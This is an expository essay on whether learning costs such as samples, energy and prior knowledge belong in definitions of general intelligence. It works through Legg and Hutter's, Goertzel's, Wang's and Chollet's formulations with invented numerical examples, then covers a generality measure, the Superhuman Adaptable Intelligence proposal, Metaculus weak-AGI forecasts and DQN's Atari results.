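# Energy and Sample Efficiency as Criteria for General Intelligence

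## What it means to put learning costs into a definition of general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could deal with many kinds of task, including ones its makers never prepared it for. Researchers contrast it with narrow AI, such as a program that can only play chess. They have no agreed definition of AGI, and one disagreement is over how to treat the resources a system uses to learn. A person can often learn a new board game in an afternoon from a page of rules and a few practice rounds, while a computer program may need millions of games to play as well. Sample efficiency means how few examples, words or interactions a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence*, an overview from the engineers' professional association, lists human sample efficiency among the proposed requirements for generality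 that researchers still dispute.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a game, one after ten examples and the other after ten million. If intelligence is defined only by what a system can do, they are equally intelligent, at least at this game. If the definition also counts the examples used in learning, the first is much more intelligent. The choice of definition matters in practice because the rules of a game can change. The first system may then need another ten examples, while the second may need another ten million, which may not be available.

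### Definitions by performance alone

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, it makes no difference whether a system learned accounting from one textbook or from every ledger ever digitized.

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed a similar test based on employment, in which the machine must have the potential to automate economically important jobs. *What is AGI?*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), leans toward this test and suggests a vocational exam for each job on a list. The essay also describes a test by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in which a robot enrolls at a university, takes classes in the same way as people and earns a degree. Unlike the vocational exams, Goertzel's test fixes the conditions of learning. The robot gets the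 same lectures as everyone else, so a very slow learner would fail even if it could pass every vocational exam given enough data.

The most exact definition by performance is a formula. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, surveyed psychologists' definitions and condensed them into the ability of an agent to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent here is anything that receives signals and chooses actions. The environment sends back observations and a reward, a number that tells the agent how well it is doing. With π for the agent and μ for an environment, universal intelligence is

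Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so every extra bit halves the environment's weight. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it excels in one complicated environment and fails in nearly all the simple ones. The formula defines intelligence but can't be used as a test, because no program can compute K in general.

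Legg and Hutter deliberately left limits on computation out of their definition of intelligence, calling clauses that impose them "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that if such limits are an unavoidable part of reality, a definition need not mention them. If they are not, and someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also imagined a rat that learns and solves problems as well as a person, and argued that nobody would call the rat more intelligent than the person because its brain is smaller.

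The rat argument concerns the resources needed to run a mind. It does not settle how to judge a rat that needs ten million lessons to learn what a person learns in ten. On that question, Legg and Hutter's formula favors the faster learner. In one of their example environments, the agent receives a reward of 2^(−k) at step k whenever it has just switched from one action to the other. The available reward halves at every step, so an agent that takes ten steps to notice the pattern has permanently lost more than 99 percent of the total. Universal intelligence therefore takes experience into account, though not computation. But it counts only experience inside the environment, so an agent that has already read a trillion words is not penalized for them.

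### Definitions with a resource clause

Other researchers included resource limits in their definitions. Goertzel's preferred wording, as MIRI quotes it, is "the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments using limited computational resources". A 2006 version leaves out the resource limit, and Legg and Hutter considered that version compatible with their own definition. The added words could mean very little, since every machine has finite computational resources. Such a requirement is also easily dropped in practice. MIRI's essay, for example, describes general intelligence as a capacity for "efficient cross-domain optimization" but then settles on the employment test, which does not measure efficiency.

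*Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2010) defines "efficient pragmatic general intelligence" as an agent's capability to achieve goals, normalized by the computational resources it uses to do so. If the normalization is simple division, an agent that scores 0.8 with 100 units of computation gets 0.008, while an agent that scores 0.6 with 10 units gets 0.06 and ranks higher. But a thermostat-like device that scores 0.01 with 0.01 units gets 1 and ranks above both, so a definition that divides by computation also needs a minimum level of achievement. Goertzel's denominator also includes only the computation used to achieve the goals, and leaves out the resources used to build or educate the agent beforehand.

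In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang treats scarcity as a condition under which an intelligent system works and does not divide performance by the resources used. Wang defines intelligence as a system's ability to adapt to its surroundings when it has "insufficient knowledge and resources" for the problems it meets. The system must be finite, work in real time, and be open to tasks whose content nobody has restricted in advance. Working in real time means that new tasks can arrive at any moment and answers lose value the later they come. A system that uses its experience as best it can counts as adaptive even when the future differs from the past and its adjustments fail. Wang does not count a fixed ability, such as that of a sorting program, as intelligence, however useful it is. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply to Wang, accepts much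 of this but argues for giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, as people do when they call an animal or a human expert intelligent.

*What is Meant by AGI?* (Xu, 2024) softens "insufficient" to "limited", so that ordinary machine learning can qualify as intelligent, and reserves "general" for systems that adapt to an open environment. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) goes further than either and makes intelligence depend on both how fast a system adapts and how much energy it uses to do so. Bennett argues for sample efficiency on the grounds that a novel situation by definition offers few examples, so a learner that needs many will fail there. That seems right for a learner that starts from nothing. A learner with broad earlier experience may need few new examples because it has already seen many related ones, and whether to count those when measuring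 its sample efficiency is a separate question.

### What there is to count

A definition that includes learning costs must specify a unit for them, such as examples seen, actions taken, hours, computation, energy or money. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Energy is measured in joules or kilowatt-hours. A watt is one joule per second, so a 1,000-watt heater uses one kilowatt-hour, or 3.6 million joules, in an hour. Learning energy is the energy a learner uses while it acquires a skill. It equals power multiplied by time, so calculating it for a brain or a computer requires knowing both how many watts it draws and how long it takes to learn.

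The same number of FLOP can also take different amounts of energy. At a trillion operations per joule, a training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 kilowatt-hours. On chips ten times as efficient, the same program and data take 28,000. Whether the second system is a better learner depends on whether the chips count as part of the learner. Bennett would not judge the program separately from the chips, on the ground that software does nothing without a body and an environment, so claims about the intelligence of software alone are pointless. Someone who wants to compare learning methods will prefer to count FLOP or examples.

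Two learners can rank in opposite orders when their efficiency is measured in different units. Suppose one program plans for an hour before every move and solves an unfamiliar game in 40 moves, while another moves once a second and needs 400. The planner makes a tenth as many moves but takes 40 hours, while the other program finishes in less than seven minutes. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces a test built from unfamiliar games, lists data, time, compute and risk as resources and uses action efficiency, the number of moves a newcomer needs, to represent them all. Fewer moves mean fewer situations explored and less exposure to danger, but not necessarily less computation, and the planner would rank higher on this measure.

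Which agent scores higher can also depend on when they are measured. Legg and Hutter describe one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, and another that explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 every round. After 100 rounds, the first agent has earned about 90 and the second about 36. After 1,000 rounds, the second is ahead, with about 936 to the first agent's 900.

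One way to choose units, proposed in a comment on the essay *Economic definition of intelligence*, is to count something as a resource only if using it means giving up something else of value. By this rule, a robot's moves on a staircase would count, but moves in a simulator that anyone can restart hardly would. The rule is sensible, but it makes the list of resources depend on the learner's purpose, which is awkward in a definition meant to cover every system.

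A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, a large set of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. In pretraining, an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to improve the network's predictions on an enormous body of text or other data. Training compute is the total number of operations used in training. Inference means running the trained model, which normally leaves the weights unchanged.

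Even so, a model can learn during inference. A user can put the rules of an invented card game and five sample hands into the prompt, the text the model receives, and the model may then play better than it would have without them. It loses the new skill when the conversation ends unless some software saves the text. Such learning complicates Xu's remark that typical machine learning systems exhibit intelligence in training and none in testing. Xu's criteria for adaptation are that performance tends to improve and that the internal state changes in a certain direction. A model that improves after five sample hands arguably meets both, even though its weights stay fixed. Such learning also makes it harder to account for learning costs, since the energy it uses would be counted as inference.

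### The accounting boundary

Any figure for the energy or data used in learning depends on an accounting boundary, the rule for how much of the learner's history to count. There are four layers to consider. The first is inherited priors, meaning what evolution gave an animal or what designers built into a machine. The second is upbringing, or pretraining for a machine. The third is learning the task itself, and the fourth is performing it.

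An invented example shows how much depends on which learning costs are counted. Petra is a large pretrained model that learns a new card game from ten sample hands in its prompt. Quill is a small network that starts with random weights and reaches the same skill after ten million hands. Engineers found Quill's design through an automated search, training 40,000 candidate networks at 50 kilowatt-hours each.

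| Layer | Petra (kWh) | Quill (kWh) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inherited priors: the search for a design | 500,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Pretraining | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Learning the card game | 0.01 | 50 |
| Playing 20,000 games | 120 | 20 |

Whether Petra or Quill is more efficient depends on which energy use is counted. If only learning the game is counted, Petra is 5,000 times as efficient. Adding the 20,000 games of play puts Quill ahead, with 70 kilowatt-hours against Petra's 120. If pretraining is added instead of play, Quill is ahead by a factor of 20,000. Adding the search for a design as well puts Petra ahead again, with about 1.5 million kilowatt-hours against Quill's 2 million.

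Petra's defenders can fairly reply that pretraining serves many tasks. Spread over 25,000 different games, it comes to 40 kilowatt-hours per game, so Petra beats Quill's 50 even with pretraining counted. Petra loses if the same energy is spread over only 10,000 games, which comes to 100 kilowatt-hours each. The boundary therefore needs a rule for dividing pretraining energy among tasks as well as a rule for including it, and the division depends on how many tasks the system will ever perform, which nobody knows in advance.

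The same problem arises with people. An adult who learns the card game in ten hands already has decades of upbringing and a nervous system shaped by evolution. Wang offers one principled way to separate learning from inheritance, defining intelligence as adaptation within the lifetime of a single system, in response to that system's own experience. In evolution, changes arise independently of experience, and selection keeps some of them. By that test pretraining belongs with upbringing, because the data drive each adjustment of the weights, while Quill's design search looks much more like evolution. Some people compare pretraining to evolution instead, because both happen before the system meets its first user. On that view Petra's million kilowatt-hours would count as inherited, and comparisons with human learners usually leave out what either side inherited.

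### Three uses of efficiency

Researchers who agree on which learning costs to count can still use the resulting number in different ways. They can make it part of the definition of intelligence, as Goertzel did in 2010 and François Chollet did in 2019. Chollet defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is roughly how much skill a system gains at new tasks relative to the prior knowledge and experience it uses. Under this kind of definition, if only learning the game counts, Petra is more intelligent than Quill, although they play equally well.

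They can also report the cost beside the score. Legg and Hutter recommend something close to this. They call getting the most intelligence per unit of computation a key goal of AI, but they don't make that ratio part of intelligence itself. Petra and Quill then have equal scores, listed with their costs of 0.01 and 50 kilowatt-hours, and readers can decide how much the difference matters for their purposes.

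Alternatively, a definition can set an efficiency threshold. A system beats the *ARC-AGI-3* test when it matches or exceeds human action efficiency, averaged over private environments that it sees for the first time. Using such a threshold doesn't require commitment to a theory of intelligence, and a system gets no extra credit for doing better than the threshold. If the limit for learning the card game is 1 kilowatt-hour, Petra passes, and so would a system that needed ninety times as much energy as she did. Lawmakers also use thresholds, but in the opposite direction. A model becomes subject to additional rules if its training took more than a set number of FLOP, because high compute use is treated as a proxy for high capability.

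## Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency

François Chollet, the creator of the Keras neural-network library, published *On the Measure of Intelligence* in 2019 while working at Google. The paper first criticizes how AI researchers measured progress, which was to pick a skill that seems to require intelligence in people, such as chess, and build a machine that beat the best human players. Chollet objected that developers can achieve a high score on almost any single skill by writing their own knowledge of the task into the program or by training it on enough data.

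Suppose a chess program only looks up moves in a table that stores good moves for ten billion positions. It plays well until it reaches a position that isn't in the table, and then it can't play at all. Adding more rows would raise its score without making it any better at dealing with new positions. According to ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs contests based on Chollet's ideas, adding skill in this way masks "a system's own generalization power". Skill is better evidence of an ability to learn in people, because a strong human player started with no knowledge of chess and has had time for only a limited number of games.

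Chollet therefore defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account priors, experience and generalization difficulty. Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) adopt this definition and state it more plainly in *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence*. If two agents reach the same proficiency at a new task, the more intelligent is the one that needed less experience, knowledge or built-in structural advantage. Their example is chimpanzees, which can learn sign language but much more slowly than people, and so seem less intelligent in that domain.

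Speed alone doesn't settle that comparison, though. According to *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026), evolution gives children a prior about what any language can be like. Under Chollet's definition, this prior counts against the child, so ranking the two species would require measuring it first.

### The terms of the formula

The formula uses the measure of complexity that Legg and Hutter call K, which Chollet writes as H. H(s) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs s, and H(s | b) is the length of the shortest program that does so given b as input. If b already contains everything in s, H(s | b) is close to 0. If b is unrelated to s, H(s | b) is about equal to H(s). The difference, H(s) − H(s | b), is the number of bits of s that b supplies.

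Chollet separates the learner from the "skill program" it produces. In a training phase, the learner receives situations from the task, responds to them and gets feedback. It then produces a skill program, which is scored on new situations in an evaluation phase.

The scope is the set of tasks over which someone wants to measure intelligence. Each task has a weight ω, for how much success at it matters to the person measuring, and a skill threshold θ, the score that the skill program must reach. A curriculum C is a sequence of situations and feedback that the learner might meet in training, and p(C) is its probability. The formula includes only curricula that bring the learner up to the threshold.

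The remaining three terms all refer to the shortest skill program that reaches the threshold. Call it S. Priors, P, are the fraction of S that the learner holds before training. With L₀ for the learner's starting state,

P = [H(S) − H(S | L₀)] / H(S).

P is 0 for a learner that starts with nothing relevant and 1 for a learner that already contains the solution. Knowing French doesn't raise P for a card game.

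Experience, E, is the relevant information in the training data. At each step t the learner is in state L_t and receives data d_t, and E adds up the bits of S that the data supply beyond what that state already contains:

E = Σ [H(S | L_t) − H(S | L_t, d_t)] / H(S), summed over all steps t.

Irrelevant data and facts the learner already has add nothing to E, so E is not a count of examples. But a fact the learner forgets or fails to absorb counts again the next time it appears, which means E can be larger than 1.

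Generalization difficulty, GD, is a measure of how far the task goes beyond the training examples. Let F be the shortest program that performs perfectly on everything in the curriculum. Then

GD = H(S | F, L₀) / H(S).

If the evaluation only repeats the training, F is already a solution and GD is about 0. If GD is close to 1, neither the simplest fit to the examples nor the learner's starting knowledge helps much. Chollet also gives a basic version without L₀, but the formula for intelligence uses the one above, which takes into account what the developers built in. The whole formula is

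Chollet defines intelligence as the average, over all tasks in the scope, of ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E), where the sum is over the successful curricula C.

The denominator is all the relevant information the learner received before and during training. A second version of the formula replaces the fixed threshold with the highest skill the learner can reach.

Petra and Quill, the two invented card players, show how the terms combine. Suppose a score of 0.8 is good enough, and the shortest program that reaches it is 1,000 bits long. The game has a weight of 1, and each learner has only one possible curriculum. Petra, the large pretrained model, starts with 700 of the 1,000 bits and gets the other 300 from ten sample hands. Quill, the small network, starts with none. Each hand changes the network's weights only slightly, so the same information is counted many times over ten million hands,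 for a total of 20,000 bits. Petra II is a later version of Petra with more card games in its pretraining data.

| | Petra | Quill | Petra II |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bits of the solution in the starting state | 700 | 0 | 900 |
| Relevant bits in the training hands | 300 | 20,000 | 100 |
| Bits missing from the starting state and the simplest fit | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| Priors, P | 0.7 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Experience, E | 0.3 | 20 | 0.1 |
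| Generalization difficulty, GD | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Score, 0.8 × GD / (P + E) | 0.16 | 0.002 | 0.04 |

Petra's score is 80 times Quill's. A factor of 20 comes from the information used and a factor of 4 from generalization difficulty, since ten million hands cover the game so thoroughly that little in the evaluation is new to Quill. Petra's total of 1,000 bits is about the minimum for any learner that arrives at exactly the program S, because all the information in S has to come from the learner's prior knowledge or experience.

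Petra II plays as well as Petra and needs fewer hands, but its score is a quarter of Petra's. Less of the problem was new to Petra II, although both received 1,000 relevant bits in total. A program with the whole game built in would have a generalization difficulty of 0 and therefore a score of 0, which is the result Chollet wanted for programs like Deep Blue.

### Why the formula counts information

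Chollet lists several other kinds of efficiency that a definition could include: the computation the learner uses to produce a skill program, the computation the program uses when it runs, the time the learner takes, the energy it uses, and the risk it runs while gathering experience. For example, an animal that tastes every berry in a forest will quickly learn which ones are poisonous, but it may die from eating one. Chollet suggests that others could add these factors to the formula, for example as penalty terms.

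Chollet left energy and risk out of his definition because he thought information efficiency was the most useful target for AI research at the time. He also noted that information efficiency is often a proxy for both, since a learner that needs fewer trials will usually use less energy and face fewer dangers.

The proxy works better for animals than for computers, which can often save trials by computing more. Suppose Petra tests a trillion candidate strategies against the ten hands and keeps the best one. Petra's score is the same as if it had found that strategy on the first attempt. The million kilowatt-hours of Petra's pretraining likewise appear in the formula only as 700 bits, and a rival that got the same 700 bits using a thousandth of the energy would score no higher. Computation can therefore increase skill much as data can, but the main formula has no term for it. *On a measure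 of intelligence* (Gurevich, 2024) is a dialogue about Chollet's paper between a computer scientist and a former student. The scientist includes using less compute among the meanings of "efficient", which is a reasonable reading of the word, though the formula doesn't measure it.

### Whether anyone can calculate it

In the dialogue, Gurevich accepts that skill-acquisition efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it and finds the formalization unconvincing. One problem is that H depends on the language in which the programs are written. Theorists usually tolerate this because changing the language changes H by at most a fixed number of bits. But Chollet's terms are ratios, and adding the same number of bits to the top and bottom of a ratio can change it greatly. If H(S | F) is 1 and H(S) is 100, the basic version of generalization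 difficulty is 1/100. In a language that makes every program a million bits longer, it becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1.

The same change of language would invalidate the comparison between Petra and Quill. Petra and Petra II would both score about 800 and Quill about 40. The score of a program with the whole game built in would rise from 0 to about 800. Choosing one language with as little built-in information as possible would prevent such results, and Gurevich grants that this could work in principle.

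The other problem has no such remedy, because no program can compute H for all inputs, even to within a fixed error. Compressing a file gives an upper limit on its complexity but doesn't show how far below that limit the true value lies. P and E are differences between complexities, so upper limits on each complexity don't give reliable limits on P or E.

Gurevich does not consider this fatal, because Chollet's approach doesn't mainly depend on the formalism, which can serve as motivation. Chollet's own benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), supports this view. It computes none of the formalism's terms but controls them by design, with a few examples per puzzle and priors close to those that people are born with. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Chollet called it "a kind of IQ test for machine intelligence". In a later, more modest remark quoted by the programmer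 Simon Willison (2025), he said that passing the first version shows that a system has some ability to handle new problems, but shows "rather little" about how much. ARC Prize avoids the need for an absolute measure by defining AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. This turns the ratio into a threshold, though using it still requires a way to compare the system's efficiency with that of humans.

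The dialogue also reports a question from Leslie Valiant, a Turing Award winner with his own formal model of a related ability he calls educability. Valiant asked what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to, since the everyday idea of intelligence is too broad for any model to fit well. The most promising answer is probably how performance changes when the task does. A lookup table and a good student can have the same score on a task but very different scores after someone changes the rules. This answer makes the definition testable, but it supports a narrower claim than a definition of intelligence as a whole.

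### Pretrained models and prior knowledge

Calculating P for a pretrained model would require knowing how much of the solution its weights already contain. Petra's developers may not know whether the pretraining text describes a similar card game, or how much of that description the model retained. Keeping test tasks secret helps by ensuring that the exact tasks were not in the training data, but the data may still contain thousands of similar ones.

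It is also unclear whether pretraining belongs under priors or experience. The choice affects the score even though the formula adds the two together, because P includes only what the model retained, while E includes relevant information every time the model failed to absorb it. Suppose each of Petra's 700 bits appeared 50 times in pretraining before the model retained it. Counting them as experience instead of priors raises their contribution from 0.7 to 35 and lowers Petra's score from 0.16 to about 0.005, even if generalization difficulty stays at 0.2.

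*Learning to Learn a Language* describes a network whose pretraining would be hard to classify as either prior or experience. The researchers pretrained the network only on artificial sequences, with no natural-language text, and drew a new random causal model to generate each artificial "language". The network could then learn to predict natural language from the text in its prompt. The paper calls what the network gained from pretraining a prior, and the researchers did choose the distribution of artificial languages. But the network learned that prior from data, which makes it experience under Wang's distinction.

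Petra II's low score points to a different difficulty. People ordinarily admire a surgeon who picks up a new operation quickly, and hardly anyone subtracts the years of studying anatomy that made it possible. Chollet replies that knowledge and intelligence are different things. The forum post *LLMs won't lead to AGI* quotes a later statement in which he describes intelligence as improvising in situations for which neither evolution nor past experience has prepared you. That description is consistent with the formula, but gathering knowledge that will make later learning easier is itself intelligent, and a learner that has done it well will score worse on the later tasks.

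Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, raises a related objection. Studies show that children learn better than adults, so if intelligence is learning efficiency, it must decline with age. Chollet's formula makes the decline steeper because it also penalizes adults for having more prior knowledge. A defender could accept this, since psychologists already distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems, from accumulated knowledge, and find that fluid intelligence declines earlier in adulthood. But the definition would still differ from how people usually talk about intelligent adults.

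Chen's other objections are weaker. Chen argues that the definition would rank AI systems far above people because they can memorize hundreds of thousands of items in a short time. But Chollet's formula measures information, not time, and a task that requires only memorization has a generalization difficulty of about 0. Chen also objects that learning curves can cross, as they did for Legg and Hutter's two agents. Chollet handles this by fixing a threshold, although the ranking can then depend on where the evaluator sets it. Finally, Chen criticizes the definition for assuming unlimited data and computing power. It doesn't, and using a larger amount of relevant data lowers a learner's score.

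### The choice of tasks

The formula does not specify which tasks belong in the scope. An evaluator who gives all the weight to card games could rank Petra above a person who has never liked cards. Chollet proposes using tasks that people deal with and measuring progress "specifically against human intelligence". Chen calls this approach somewhat anthropocentric.

Chollet openly accepts the restriction. He relies partly on the "no free lunch" theorem in machine learning, which shows that no learning method beats all others when averaged over every possible problem. A learner that is good at some problems must be worse at others, so intelligence always has a scope, and human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. For instance, people are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a page but much worse at finding the longest one. Chollet therefore thinks that evaluators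 should state the scope they are testing, and that comparisons are fair only between systems with the same scope.

The range of human tasks is still much wider than any existing test covers. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares several families of AGI definitions as possible public standards, and rates the skill-acquisition family highly for being testable, requiring breadth and specifying whom it compares machines with. The sharpest criticism of this family is that the test may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. Its defenders answer that the puzzles are deliberately diverse and easy for people, so failing them reveals a real gap.

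The high mark for testability and the criticism both apply more to the ARC benchmark than to the formula. The formula covers any specified scope but nobody can calculate it, whereas the benchmark gives definite scores only on puzzles. Good scores support a claim about general learning efficiency only if systems that learn puzzles efficiently also learn other things efficiently, and neither the formula nor the benchmark establishes that.

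### Measuring generality without the cost of learning

In 2021, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues published a measure that treats generality as a separate quantity. They start with a scale of difficulty and plot what fraction of tasks an agent solves at each level. Capability, written Ψ, is the area under this curve. Generality is high if the agent's successes cover the easy tasks completely before they extend to harder ones. If D is the average difficulty of the tasks the agent solves, they define

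spread = √(Ψ × (2D − Ψ)), and generality = 1 / spread.

If task difficulty ranges from 0 to 10, an agent that solves everything up to 5 and nothing beyond has a capability of 5. The average difficulty of its successes is 2.5, so its spread is 0 and its generality is infinite. An agent that solves half the tasks at every level also has a capability of 5, but the average difficulty of its successes is 5 and its spread is 5, so its generality is 0.2. A specialist that solves only the tasks above 5 has the same capability and a generality of about 0.14.

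The researchers applied the measure to tests of people, animals and machines. In one test, 48 people and 12 computer programs completed series of letters. Two programs that used arithmetic progressions had high capability but lower generality than most of the people. They solved some difficult series of the kind they were built for but failed simple ones of other kinds. For this test, the researchers measured difficulty with a variant of H that also includes running time and, unlike H, is computable.

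The results depend on how the researchers measured difficulty. They also compared 419 programs that identify iris species from flower measurements. When they rated a flower as difficult if similar flowers belonged to other species, the most general program was a type of decision tree. When they measured difficulty by the number of questions a decision tree needs to classify the flower, a different method was the most general.

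Their experiments measured what the subjects could already do, regardless of how they had learned it. A lookup table that covered every task up to level 5 would count as perfectly general, and so would a network that had needed a billion examples to reach the same curve. The researchers say that the measure could apply to learning too, if the difficulty of a task depended on how much training and help it came with, but they leave this to future research. Their work makes it possible to distinguish a system that is broad but learns slowly from one that learns quickly within a narrow range. Chollet's average combines breadth and learning speed, so a very high score on a few tasks can make up for zeros on the rest.

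### Keeping learning and dropping generality

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, want to keep the emphasis on learning but drop generality as a goal. They define Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as the capability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks outside the human domain. They measure it by how fast an agent acquires new skills. They say Chollet's definition is the closest to theirs, but they label it "Not Consistent" because Chollet calls an ability general and then admits that it is general only in a limited sense. The disagreement is mostly about the word "general", since both sides think human abilities cover a small part of all possible tasks.

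Goldfeder and colleagues give the example of Magnus Carlsen, often considered the greatest chess player in history, who seems good at chess only in comparison with other people. Ordinary computers play far better, and writing a program that beats him is no longer difficult. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this line of argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They consider the brain extremely general because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have finite time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether to count the resources that learning requires, since the brain may well be general if they are ignored but is specialized once they are included.

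The same reasoning supports Goldfeder and colleagues' case for specialists. A system with a fixed amount of energy can use it to learn a few tasks well or spread it over so many that each gets almost none. They expect a system that both predicts how proteins fold and folds laundry to be worse at the protein task than one that does only that. The argument is weaker when tasks share structure, because what a system learns for one then helps with the others, which is why Petra's pretraining was worthwhile. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help in such cases.

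SAI also differs from Chollet's definition in how it treats prior knowledge. Chollet's formula ranks Petra II below Petra, but Petra II learned the card game from fewer hands, so it ranks higher on speed of adaptation if those hands take less time. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend self-supervised learning, in which a system extracts general knowledge from large amounts of unlabeled data, to make later adaptation faster. This makes sense for someone who wants a useful machine, but it brings back Chollet's original worry, because developers can increase speed of adaptation by adding pretraining data, just as they can increase skill.

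Two of the proposal's main terms are imprecise. "Speed" could be measured in hours, examples or computation. Goldfeder and colleagues say they have not precisely defined utility, which determines whether a task outside the human domain counts, and they leave the choice between economic value, social agreement and other standards to later work. They reject human performance as the benchmark for progress, but the first half of their definition still requires a system to exceed it.

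## Atari games and the 100-hour condition in a forecasting question

A forecasting website has to define words like "speed" because someone eventually has to decide which predictions came true. One question on Metaculus, a site where volunteers forecast future events, measures learning speed in hours of play. In that question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, Anthony (2020) asked for the date on which the public first learns of a single system that meets four conditions.

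*Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) lists four tasks and describes them as easy for a typical college-educated person. The system must pass as human in a Turing test. It must score at least 90 percent on a set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", in which the reader must work out what "it" refers to. On the math section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, it must match a student at the 75th percentile, working from images of the pages. It must also learn Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 Atari game in which an explorer climbs through an underground pyramid. Using only the screen and the standard controls, it must explore all 24 rooms of the first level after "the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play".

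The system must also be "unified", so four specialized programs in one package would not count. It must be able, for example, to explain its SAT answers and report on its progress in the game.

### Why the question has a sample limit

Anthony had already asked about the same game in 2017, in *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?*, and forecasters' final estimate was June 2019. By January 2020, programs had beaten the average human score, but only after thousands of hours of play. Without the 100-hour limit, they would have nearly met the Atari condition on the day Anthony posted the new question. A 2016 survey asked AI researchers when a program would outperform professional game testers on all Atari games, with no game-specific knowledge and no limit on practice. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, judged in *Atari early* (2020)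 that this had probably happened by April 2020.

The 100-hour limit also makes the Atari condition a test of how efficiently a system learns, while the language tests measure only what it can already do. The SAT condition originally limited training data too, allowing fewer than ten SAT exams but permitting other math problems. Developers who train a model on much of the public web would struggle to show that they had complied, and by 2026 the question no longer included that limit.

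From early 2023 to spring 2026, the median forecast, the date that forecasters consider equally likely to be too early or too late, moved later about as fast as time passed. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) reported an expected date a little over two years away. In mid-2025, Metaculus forecasters still expected to wait more than a year and a half.

| When forecasters made the estimate | Median date | Time left |
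|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | About mid-2025 | Just over 2 years |
| Mid-2025 | February 7, 2027 | About 20 months |
| Late October 2025 | October 17, 2027 | 2 years |
| Spring 2026 | June 23, 2028 | About 2 years |
| Second half of 2026 | September 3, 2027 | About 1 year |

The question was still open on Metaculus at the time of the most recent estimate, and forecasters gave a 50 percent chance that the date would fall between September 23, 2026 and November 1, 2029. The median was almost ten months earlier than in the spring 2026 Metaculus estimate, which is the only shift to an earlier date in the table.

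The question remains open because the Atari condition has not been met. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, an essay about trying out OpenAI's computer-using agent Operator, calls the question "resolved in spirit" apart from that condition. In February 2026 Blockchain News reported that it was the only condition left and took this as evidence of a gap in "embodied or interactive competence".

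That inference is shaky, because the question stays open until someone demonstrates a qualifying system or a system's developers credibly state that it qualifies. Companies gain little from doing either for a game from 1984. Researchers also seem to have lost interest in the game. In Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model* (2021), forecasters predicted a record of about 1.08 million points by February 2023 for programs without built-in knowledge of the game, but the actual record was 43,791.

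A smaller Metaculus question, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), suggests that the sample limit may not be the main obstacle. Its limit is 30 minutes, 200 times stricter than 100 hours, yet in November 2025 its median forecast was April 2026, a year and a half before the median for the 100-hour question. The comparison is weak because only about 60 people had made forecasts, but they may have expected a specialized program to learn the game quickly long before a general system did.

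### From 926 hours to two

Atari games run at 60 frames a second, so 100 hours of play is 21.6 million frames. Researchers run the games in an emulator, software that imitates the console, often much faster than real time and in many copies at once. The phrase "equivalent of" in the condition means that the playing time of every copy counts toward the 100 hours.

The standard reference point is DQN, which Mnih and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015). In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and gradually learns to choose those that lead to more reward, which in these games means points. DQN's neural network takes the last four frames it has received as input and estimates the total future reward for each possible joystick action. DQN usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one.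 It stores what happened and keeps adjusting its estimates to fit samples from this memory.

The researchers trained a separate copy of DQN on each of 49 Atari games, for 200 million frames or about 926 hours per game. DQN reached at least 75 percent of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. The tester had practiced each game for about two hours, so DQN had over 450 times as much experience.

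DQN scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge. To earn the first points, the player has to climb down ladders, cross a gap, avoid a rolling skull and pick up a key. Random actions almost never complete that sequence, so the program has no reward to learn from.

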